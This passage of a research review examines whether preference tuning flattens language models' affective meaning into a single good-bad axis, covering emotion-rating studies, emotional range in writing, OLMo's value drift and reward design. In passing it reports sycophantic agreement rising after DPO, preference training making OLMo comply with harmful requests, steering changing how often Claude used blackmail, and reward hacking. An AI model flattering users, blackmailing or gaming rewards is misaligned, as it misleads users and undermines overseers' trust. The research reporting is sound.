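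The original dominance ratings followed arousal more closely than valence. Across the 20 situations, they correlate at 0.88 with ChatGPT's arousal ratings and −0.38 with its valence ratings, calculated from the published table. Broekens and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT was confused about whose experience to rate. Without the definition, it gave a situation in which attackers close in with knives a dominance of 0.73 out of 1, which fits the attackers. With the definition, it gave 0.11, which fits the victim. Its dominance rating for a hurricane tearing off a roof also fell, from 0.64 to 0.23.

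Both original ratings would make sense as ratings of potency, since a knife attack and a hurricane are powerful. So the negative correlation may partly reflect the difference between potency and dominance rather than a lost dimension.

The later correlation of 0.93 is also limited evidence of a separate dominance dimension, because a model with only a good–bad axis could do nearly as well. ChatGPT's valence ratings alone correlate at 0.89 with people's dominance ratings for these situations. For example, winning a match is pleasant and gives a feeling of control, while facing an attack is unpleasant and takes it away.

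Emotion words separate the two dimensions better. Broekens and colleagues printed human and ChatGPT ratings for 20 of them, including *controlling*, *aggressive*, *loved* and *confused*. The correlations between dimensions are as follows:

| Pair of dimensions | People | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Valence and dominance | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Valence and arousal | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Arousal and dominance | 0.44 | 0.58 |

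Valence explains 47% of the variance in people's dominance ratings and 38% in ChatGPT's, so ChatGPT's ratings show no rating collapse for these words. For example, ChatGPT rated *controlling* as unpleasant (0.16) but very dominant (0.84). Its ratings also pass the second check, which guards against random answers, because people's and ChatGPT's dominance ratings still correlate at 0.51 after removing what valence predicts from each.

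ChatGPT made at least one mistake of the kind a collapse would produce. It rated *loved* high in dominance, at 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, while people rated the word very pleasant but slightly low in dominance, at −0.18 on a scale from −1 to 1.

Twenty words are too few to show whether the small differences in the table are real. The study also had no base model for comparison. Still, OpenAI had trained this version of ChatGPT with RLHF, so the ratings show that a preference-tuned model can distinguish unpleasantness from weakness when a prompt explains the scale.

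Newer models also generally match human ratings less closely on dominance than on valence or arousal. Conde and colleagues found this with the Glasgow ratings, even when the models received the same instructions as the human raters. The gap could come from the models or from the human ratings, since people tend to agree less about dominance than about valence.

### Do good impressions spread to other scores?

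Psychologists call a similar problem in human raters the halo effect. A teacher who likes an essay may give it high marks for organisation, grammar and ideas without judging each one separately. A model that rated every good thing as strong and lively would make much the same mistake.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of automated essay marking, tested whether models have a larger halo effect than people. Good writers tend to do well on several traits, so scores for different traits correlate even when a rater judges each one carefully. The study therefore removed the part of each score that a statistical model could predict and measured how strongly the remainders correlated across traits.

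In the first comparison, the models seemed to have a larger halo effect than most of the human raters. Their average was 0.26, while human raters had between 0.00 and 0.07 on one set of essays and 0.26 on another. But the models and people had not scored the same traits under the same conditions. When the researchers had the models score the traits that people had scored, and analysed both sets of scores together, the result reversed:

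| Essays | Models' range | Models' median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No model had a larger halo effect than the more affected human rater on either set. Essay traits differ from affective dimensions, and this study also had no base models. But the result makes it less likely that tuned models generally reduce everything to one judgment.

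### Strength and liveliness in models' descriptions

*VIBE* tests whether models' writing conveys affect beyond good and bad. Six instruction-tuned models each wrote short evaluations of 2,613 subjects, including politicians, countries, religions and historical events. Another model then scored how each text portrayed its subject on valence, arousal and dominance, from 0 to 1. Valence was close to neutral in 3,185 texts, and 41% of these had arousal or dominance scores away from neutral. One text about the Mongol invasions scored 0.5 for valence, 0.8 for arousal and 1.0 for dominance, so it portrayed them as intense and powerful without praising or condemning them.

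This result depends heavily on the scorer. The share fell from 41% to less than 1% when a second model's ratings also had to show the same kind of departure from neutral. Across a larger set of texts, the two scorers' ratings correlated at 0.95 for valence, 0.57 for dominance and 0.42 for arousal. Even the dominance correlation could come from valence. If each scorer's dominance ratings correlated at 0.76 with valence and were otherwise unrelated, the two sets of dominance ratings would still correlate at about 0.58.

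A comparison with people gave better results, but it has a similar weakness. For 325 subjects, the main scorer's ratings correlated with human ones at 0.94 for valence, 0.86 for dominance and 0.77 for arousal. But people chose emotion labels, which the researchers converted into fixed values on all three dimensions. A label such as "admiration" therefore set valence, arousal and dominance together, so the comparison can't show how well the scorer separates them.

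The wording of the question also affects dominance scores most. When the scorer rated the tone of the whole text instead of its portrayal of the subject, dominance changed by an average of 0.17, compared with about 0.09 for valence and arousal. As with ChatGPT and the knife attack, this may be because a text can describe a powerful event while conveying the helplessness of its victims.

*VIBE* gives some evidence that the three dimensions don't collapse completely in tuned models' writing, but the scorers agree too little to establish how much strength and liveliness the texts convey. It also includes no base models, so it can't show whether preference tuning reduced either one.

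### What happens when users ask for stronger emotion?

Tuned models tend to express the emotion a user asks for, but too weakly. In *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample*, Kim and Khalid (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to write with a requested level of valence and arousal, each from −1 to 1. For each prompt and target, they sampled several answers from the original model and used a separate network to estimate each one's valence and arousal. They then used DPO to make the model more likely to produce answers closer to the target.

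To test the result, the researchers varied the requested level and fitted a line to the level in the model's answers. The slope of this line, which they call the gain, is 1 if the answers change as much as the request and 0 if the answers don't change. The gain was 0.26 for valence and 0.13 for arousal. When the researchers asked for the maximum valence of 1, the answers averaged about 0.19.

A correlation alone would not have shown this problem. Requested and measured valence correlated at 0.94 because the answers became more positive whenever the request did, even though they didn't become positive enough.

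Kim and Khalid trace the weak response to the answers available for training. Before DPO, the most extreme answer to a prompt typically differed from neutral by only about 0.22 in valence and 0.13 in arousal. If the target is 1 and the candidates have valences of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.22, DPO rewards the answer at 0.22, the closest available. The model learns to be slightly more cheerful, but there is no ecstatic answer for DPO to reward. Replacing the written target with learned control signals did not help, which suggests that the model's understanding of the request was not the main problem.

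The researchers then spread the targets evenly over the whole range, sampled 16 answers per prompt, and raised the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more common.

| Model and training | Valence gain | Arousal gain |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, targets from ordinary text | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Llama, evenly spread targets | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Llama, evenly spread targets and wider sampling | 0.40 | 0.14 |
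| Qwen3 8B, evenly spread targets and wider sampling | 0.44 | 0.25 |

Given a headline about a breakthrough in autism research, the first Llama model called it "a very encouraging development", while the one trained with wider sampling began "I'm thrilled to hear about the latest breakthrough". But the wider-sampling model's arousal gain (0.14 ± 0.07) hardly improved on average and varied a lot between training runs.

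The gains give a rough measure of how one-dimensional the writing is. If users asked for every combination of valence and arousal equally often, and each request affected only its own dimension, gains of 0.26 for valence and 0.13 for arousal would put 80% of the resulting variance in valence. With gains of 0.40 and 0.14, the share would be 89%. The improved training made Llama's writing more emotional, but mostly by widening its range along the good–bad axis.

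The difference between valence and arousal may come partly from the measurement. The scoring network's ratings matched human ratings much better on valence (0.79) than on arousal (0.55), so it could have missed changes in arousal that readers would notice. No human readers checked the answers. A second scoring network showed the same weak response, but the researchers had trained both on the same collection of mostly neutral text.

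This is output narrowing in that the writing covers much less emotional range than requested. It does not show that DPO caused the narrowing, because the starting model had already been through instruction and preference tuning, and its answers were close to neutral before the new training began. A pretrained base model might produce more extreme candidates, or it might also stay near neutral because most ordinary text does.

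Other chat models show the same imbalance. In *Don't Get Too Excited*, Fazzi, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) had 12 open models play characters with a stated emotion, such as a 17-year-old who feels very unpleasant and very excited. Without examples to imitate, all 12 followed the requested valence more closely than the requested arousal. The size of the gap depended on the model, as it did with Llama and Qwen3. For Mistral 7B, the correlations were 0.78 for valence and 0.17 for arousal, while for Llama 3.2 3B they were 0.68 and 0.58.

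In conversations between two characters, those given a negative emotion often sounded more than two steps more positive than requested on a five-step scale. Some pairs also grew more alike as they talked. When two excited Llama 3 characters talked, one happy and one unhappy, their valence differed by 2.0 steps at the start and 0.2 after 20 rounds. With Mistral, the difference fell only from 1.9 to 1.4. Fazzi and colleagues did not test base models, so it is unclear how much of this convergence comes from tuning.

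A model's usual tone can also change without its range narrowing. *Beyond the “Feeling” of AI* compared academic writing and found that GPT-4o expressed optimism at 8 times the human rate and GPT-5 Mini at 3 times. These averages don't show whether either model could write a bleak or furious passage on request.

### Which studies compare training stages?

Only two of these studies of ratings and writing compare models at different stages of training. *Multilingual Sentiment-Aware Text Summarization* (Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues, 2026) measured sentiment in summaries before and after preference tuning. *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) compared preference-tuned models with base or instruction-tuned versions, but studied colour associations and similarity judgments instead of affect.

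| Study | Earlier training stage compared | Effect found |
|---|---|---|
| Combs and colleagues | None | Unusual correlations between dimensions, possibly rating collapse |
| *Cultura Ignota* | None | Neither |
| Conde and colleagues | None | Neither |
| Ogg and colleagues | None | Neither |
| Kriegmair and Wulff | None | Neither |
| Broekens and colleagues | None | Neither |
| *LLM Judges as Raters* | None | Neither |
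| *VIBE* | None | Neither |
| Kim and Khalid | None before instruction tuning | Output narrowing |
| Fazzi and colleagues | None | Output narrowing |
| Krasitskii and colleagues | Supervised fine-tuning | Output narrowing in sentiment |
| Murthy and colleagues | Base or instruction tuning | Neither, but less diversity between simulated people |

Krasitskii and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. They then measured sentiment variance, which is how much the sentiment scores within a text differ. It was 0.210 after supervised fine-tuning. RLHF lowered it by 42% to 0.121, and DPO lowered it by 34% to 0.138. This is the most direct evidence that preference tuning narrows emotional range in writing.

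The summaries were also less emotionally varied than the original texts in all eight languages tested. But any short summary may lose some of the original's emotional variation, so the comparison with supervised fine-tuning is more informative. The researchers had also translated the texts by machine, which could have changed the strength of the sentiment.

They attribute most of the loss of variety in sentiment to the KL penalty, because sentiment varied less in their experiments when the penalty was stronger. This is hard to reconcile with the training objective, in which the penalty keeps a model close to its starting point. The starting point here was the fine-tuned model, which had the most varied sentiment. A reward that favored neutral-sounding summaries would better explain the initial loss, but not why a stronger penalty made it worse.

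The measure covers only positive and negative sentiment, so it can't show whether the range of strength or liveliness also narrowed. If only sentiment narrowed, the result would fit the toy model's prediction that rewarding a moderate tone reduces variety in evaluation first, the opposite of a collapse onto the good–bad axis.

Murthy and colleagues studied a different kind of narrowing. They simulated groups of people with ten open models, creating different individuals by varying the sampling temperature or the prompt. In one task, each simulated person chose a colour twice for words such as *chalk* and *obligation*, so that the researchers could separate differences between people from one person's inconsistency. In another, the simulated people answered questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin.

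In every model, the simulated people's colour choices varied less than real people's. Preference-tuned models were usually about as diverse as their base or instruction-tuned versions, or less so, although Google's Gemma models were an exception when the researchers varied the temperature. Low diversity between people is different from a collapse of the three dimensions, because people with identical opinions could still distinguish goodness, strength and liveliness.

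However, low diversity in models' answers could partly explain why their ratings look too extreme. Ogg and colleagues also found that repeated runs of a model disagreed less than people did. Suppose half of human raters give a word a potency of 4 and half give it 0, for an average of 2. A model that always answers 4 would seem to exaggerate, but it would agree exactly with half of the raters. Comparing models with individual raters as well as with averages would show how much of the exaggeration remains.

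## What would a collapse mean for how models represent values?

A model that had lost potency and activity could still tell good from bad, but it would have trouble telling one kind of good or bad from another. How much this mattered would depend on whether the model uses affective meaning to judge people and actions, and there is little evidence on that. Sociologists have studied for decades how affective meaning is linked to such judgments in people, and their work shows which distinctions a model could lose.

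### Values that differ in strength or liveliness

A cruel tyrant and a negligent bystander are both bad, but the tyrant is strong and active while the bystander is weak and passive, so the tyrant needs restraining and the bystander needs prodding. Bergstrand and Jasper sort the stock characters of political stories by moral intent and power. Heroes are good and strong, victims are good and weak, villains are bad and strong, and minions, including cowardly bystanders, are bad and weak. Without the distinction in power, heroes would be indistinguishable from victims, and villains from minions.

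Good acts can differ in the same way. Protecting someone and comforting them are both kind, but protecting takes more force. A child facing an attacker needs protection, and a grieving child needs comfort. Both acts get the same evaluation score, so the score can't show which one the situation calls for.

An honest answer can be firm or timid. Suppose a user asks whether a business plan will work, and it won't. The model could state firmly that the rent alone exceeds the expected income, or timidly suggest that the user might want to look at the rent again. Both answers are honest, but only the firm one is likely to stop the user from signing the lease.

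Preference tuning can make a model more likely to give in to users. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that OLMo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO. This doesn't show that the model lost its representation of strength. The rate also depended on the data, and was higher after training on pairs that contrasted a large model's answers with a small model's than after training on pairs that GPT had judged.

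### Deflection

Affect control theory, which David Heise introduced in the 1970s, describes how events change people's impressions of one another. Each role has a usual EPA profile, and an event can leave an impression that differs from it. To predict these impressions, researchers fit regression equations to the ratings people give after reading about events such as an employee greeting an employer. Deflection is the summed squared gap between the usual profile $(E, P, A)$ and the impression $(E', P', A')$:

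$$D = (E - E')^2 + (P - P')^2 + (A - A')^2$$

A full calculation adds the same sum for the behaviour and for the person it is directed at. According to the theory, people try to keep deflection low, either through what they do next or by reinterpreting what happened. Mostafavi and colleagues give the example of a grandmother who fights with her grandchild. Both feel distressed, and one may apologise to restore the usual impression. Two enemy soldiers fighting in a battle feel no such pressure, because fighting fits their roles.

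For a worked example, take a bodyguard whose role has the profile (2.0, 1.5, 0.5). The numbers are invented.

| Event | Impression left | Deflection | Deflection on evaluation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bodyguard snaps at the client | (1.0, 1.4, 0.4) | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| The bodyguard runs away from an attacker | (1.0, −1.0, 0.4) | 7.26 | 1.00 |

Snapping at the client and running away both lower the bodyguard's evaluation by one point, so an observer with only a good–bad axis would find them equally surprising. An observer with all three dimensions would find about seven times as much deflection in running away, with potency accounting for 6.25 of the total 7.26. An apology might be enough to repair the damage from snapping, but a bodyguard who ran away would have to show some strength.

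A partial loss of potency would matter too, because the formula squares the gaps. Halving the spread of a model's potency scores would cut potency's contribution from 6.25 to 1.56 and lower the deflection for running away to 2.57.

Losing potency could even distort judgments of how bad someone is. The theory has a separate equation for combining an adjective with a role. In the version that Mostafavi and colleagues reproduce, the evaluation of the combination is

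$$E = -0.17 + 0.62E_m - 0.14P_m - 0.18A_m + 0.50E_r$$

where $m$ marks the adjective's scores and $r$ marks the role's. Suppose two adjectives both score −2 on evaluation and 0 on activity, but one scores 1.5 on potency and the other −1.5. Attached to a role with a neutral evaluation, the strong adjective gives −1.62 and the weak one −1.20. People therefore judge the strong bad person to be somewhat worse, while a model without potency would judge the two the same.

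### How OLMo's values changed during training

In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels tracked 265 values, such as *trauma responsiveness*, *goal orientation* and *luxury*, through the training of OLMo 3 7B Instruct. They tested the model after pretraining, after each of two rounds of SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

The test has 43,960 queries, each of which sets two values against each other. A second model compared OLMo's answer with sample responses graded from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). The value that the answer favoured more counted as the winner. The researchers then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the results to give each value a single score at each stage.

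The scores changed most during the second round of SFT and during DPO, and least during the final reinforcement learning. SFT raised values related to safety, and DPO lowered them again. This fits experiments by the interpretability company Goodfire, described by OLMo's developer, Ai2, in which preference training made OLMo more likely to comply with harmful requests, such as requests for dangerous instructions as part of a story.

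Sun and colleagues found that most of the change during DPO came from OLMo refusing less often. For some values, the sample responses that favoured the value most strongly were refusals; a model could show respect for intellectual property, for example, by declining to help. A model that began to refuse less would therefore seem to care less about many values at once. When the researchers rewrote the test so that neither the queries nor the sample responses involved refusals, changes in the scores still followed, though less strongly, how closely each value had been tied to refusal in the original test.

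The direction of the change depended on the content of the comparisons, not on DPO itself. When the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a smaller DPO dataset, values linked to refusal rose.

These results show that the changes in OLMo's values lay largely along one axis, but they don't show that its values lost dimensions. If DPO lowered the scores for *trauma responsiveness* and *age appropriateness* by one point each, the difference between them would not change. The researchers also computed a direction in the model's activations for each value, and the two main components of these directions separated safe from unsafe values and emotion from logic. But they did not test whether those components accounted for more of the variance after DPO than before. None of the components measured potency or activity.

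*May research note*, on mapping the space of models' values, describes a measure that would be more useful here. It trains OLMo 2 7B to prioritise one of nine values and records how much each of the others shifts:

$$M_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij} - a_{0j}}{1 - a_{0j}}$$

Here $a_{0j}$ is how often the model prioritised value $j$ at the start, and $a_{ij}$ is how often it did so after training on value $i$. A rise from 40% to 70% gives 0.5, because it is half of the possible increase. If all nine values lay on a single axis, all rows of the table would be proportional to each other. Comparing tables made before and after DPO would show whether the values had become more entangled.

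Other studies disagree about how much preference tuning changes values. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked the stances that Llama 3 and Qwen3 models expressed on topics such as immigration, and found that SFT mostly set those stances and later preference tuning rarely changed them. The mix of opinions in the data may explain the disagreement. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B with SFT on different mixtures of Democratic and Republican answers to survey questions. Some versions sided almost entirely with one party. DPO on a balanced mixture changed their leanings little, while a second round of SFT on a nearly balanced mixture brought all 11 back to neutral. DPO may therefore change values mainly when its data lean clearly one way, as OLMo's data seem to have done on refusals.

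### Is affective meaning the same as values?

A model could lose affective meaning without losing values, or the reverse. For example, a tyrant and a bystander differ in potency, or how strong they seem, but also in what they did, because the tyrant caused harm that the bystander failed to prevent. A model that stores those facts could tell them apart without a potency axis.

Deflection doesn't measure right and wrong either. Using Heise's software, Bergstrand and Jasper found a deflection of only 1.4 when a villain harms a victim, which people expect, and 12.6 when a villain helps one. Deflection is also a limited measure of what people expect. Kelly (2016), in *Discordantly Meaningful*, found that whether an event fits its institution can outweigh deflection. For example, people aren't surprised when a judge jails a stranger in court, even though the act is harsh.

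Preliminary evidence also points to a value direction that differs from affective ones. *I built a public arena where people attack a pro human*, a forum post, describes a direction for "pro-human values" in OLMo 3 32B. In early checks, the direction didn't seem to measure only sentiment or only action versus passivity. Those checks roughly approximate evaluation and activity, and none of them covers potency.

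Still, a model can recognise a value but choose by style. *Do LLMs Learn Our Preferences or Just Our Behaviors?* summarises an experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues in which nine models saw examples that always paired a value with a writing style, such as kindness with formal language. When new options separated the two, the models followed the value only 30% of the time, which is worse than chance. They chose correctly when told which option embodied which value. This evidence is indirect, because formality is not an affective dimension and the models learned from examples in the prompt rather than through training. But if models follow style this readily, a model that could no longer distinguish a firm tone from a timid one could act on different values, even if it could still define "firm" and "timid".

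### One ranking, many qualities

A model has to rank its options in order to choose, and the ranking can draw on many separate qualities. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inside you are many wolves*, applied a psychological model of polite speech to language models. A speaker has to tell someone what they thought of, for example, a cake that deserves one star. The eight possible remarks are "terrible", "bad", "good", "amazing" and their negations. People who try to be both honest and kind often choose something indirect, such as "not amazing". In the psychological model, the total value of a remark is

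$$U = \omega_{\text{inf}}U_{\text{inf}} + \omega_{\text{soc}}U_{\text{soc}} + \omega_{\text{pre}}U_{\text{pre}}$$

The three terms stand for how much the listener learns, how good the remark makes them feel, and how the speaker comes across. Honesty and kindness stay separate until the terms are added into one total.

Murthy and colleagues repeatedly estimated these weights while tuning Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on preferences. Training on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data raised the weight on the listener's feelings, while training on UltraFeedback raised the weight on information. The largest shifts came in the first quarter of training, and the choice of starting model seemed to matter more than the dataset or the training method. Preference tuning therefore did not always shift the weights toward pleasantness. However, the formula has three weights by design, so fitting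 it would produce three numbers even for a model with a single internal dimension.

A single ranking becomes a problem if it stays the same in every situation. *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings* gave each value one score per model and used the scores to predict choices they had not been fitted to. Accuracy ranged from 62.4% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 88.1% for xAI's Grok-4, where chance is 50%. Either o4-mini's priorities depend heavily on the situation or its choices are noisy. Priorities should depend somewhat on the situation, since protecting people should outrank comforting them during an attack but not at a funeral. A model needs something like potency to recognise when a situation calls for force.

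### People lean on evaluation too

Human judgments also mix strength with goodness. In the American ratings that Bergstrand and Jasper analysed, evaluation and potency correlate at 0.48 across identities such as *hero* and *baby*. Only 15 of the 50 worst-rated identities have potency scores above 1, which Bergstrand and Jasper interpret as a cultural reluctance to admit that disapproved people are strong. A model with the same correlation would be no more collapsed than these human ratings.

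A correlation of 0.48 between evaluation and potency leaves 77% of the variance in potency unexplained by evaluation, so tuning could still remove much of the distinction between them. The human tendency to link strength with goodness also has a drawback that a collapse would worsen. Only 5 of the 50 least powerful identities had positive evaluations, and three of those were *baby*, *infant* and *toddler*. Bergstrand and Jasper note that pity for victims can turn into contempt. If a model linked strength even more closely to goodness, it might represent weak people as bad and respond with the least sympathy to those who most need help.

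### Would fewer dimensions make a model easier to audit?

If a model's values lay on a few axes, an auditor would have less to check. Sun and colleagues' results give this some support. The team predicted how DPO would change OLMo's values from the training data alone, with a rank correlation of 0.74 between predicted and actual changes. Using only the main components of the value directions sometimes worked slightly better than using the full directions, and 1% of a dataset gave similar predictions to the whole.

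This argument supports simplifying the auditor's summary, though, not the model. An auditor can always reduce a detailed set of activations to two or three axes and return to the details when something looks wrong. If the model itself had merged the tyrant with the bystander, those details would not exist. Overlapping axes also make a model harder to correct, because steering along one axis also shifts the model along the others.

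Monitoring a model with a valence probe alone is risky for the same reason. It would give the same reading for the bodyguard who snaps and the one who runs away. It would also put both sadness and desperation on the negative side, although steering towards them had opposite effects on how often Claude used blackmail. And a low reading might only mean that a task is going badly, because reward training strengthens a direction related to success and failure.

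Adding linear probes for potency and activity would take little work, but developers would have to test them with evaluation held fixed and refit them after each training stage. If the refitted probes showed a real loss of either distinction, Liu and colleagues' results suggest trying SFT on examples that restore it before more DPO, although they tested only political opinions.

### Would separate scores preserve more?

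One possible remedy is to score several attributes of each answer separately, instead of asking only which answer is better. Separate scores keep information that is lost when, for example, developers reduce UltraFeedback's four ratings to one choice. But most training methods still need one number for each answer, and combining the scores can lose that information again.

Suppose a rubric gives 3 points for stating a problem plainly and 3 for tact. A plain but tactless answer and a tactful answer that never names the problem both get 3 out of 6. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) proves that a reward based on total points can't distinguish them. The paper proposes weighting each criterion by how well it separates better answers from worse ones, a method borrowed from educational testing. In the simpler version, weights of 2 for plainness and 1 for tact would break the tie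 in favour of the plain answer. But the reward is still one number, so other combinations can tie, and the weights would favour plainness over tact whether or not the user needed plainness.

*Open Rubric System* (2026) instead compares two answers on each criterion and combines the results outside the judging model. Developers can read and edit the criteria, so they can see whether firmness counts at all. The trade-off is therefore easier to inspect, but the reasons for a preference can still be obscured when the results are combined.

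A reward model's activations can retain distinctions that its score doesn't show. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the final activations of reward models to detect six qualities. For one model built on Llama 3, the classifiers were 83.2% accurate for harmlessness, 79.5% for verbosity and 66.0% for helpfulness. No reward model ranked high on all six qualities. Some of the accuracies may be misleading. Five of the 16 models in the main comparison scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, perhaps because their classifiers always gave the most common label.

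These internal distinctions may affect the language model that the reward model trains. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models and used each to tune the same language model. The better a reward model's activations captured a quality, the better the tuned model did on it, with correlations above 0.8 for all six qualities. However, the reward models were trained on different amounts of data, and more data could have improved both results. The researchers suggest training reward models on several objectives, but this experiment doesn't test whether that would help.

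*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) tests a combination of single-score and multi-attribute reward models. On prompts unlike the training data, adding attribute scores helped prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without giving good answers. But a weak multi-attribute model on its own was worse than an ordinary single-score model at picking the best of several answers. The paper also proves that, if the two kinds of score are positively correlated, a high single score guarantees a minimum average across the attributes. However, the plain answer and the tactful one could have the same average, so an average doesn't preserve the distinction between them.

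None of this evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that multi-attribute rewards preserve strength or liveliness. Most of the attributes, such as correctness and coherence, are ways for an answer to be good, so a model could satisfy all of them in the same mild tone. Adding a score for firmness might make the problem worse if it favoured one fixed level, since a reward like that narrowed potency in the toy model of preference tuning. The score would need a target that changes with the request, as in Kim and Khalid's training on requested levels of valence and arousal. It could then reward both a firm warning about the lease and a gentle reply to someone in mourning.
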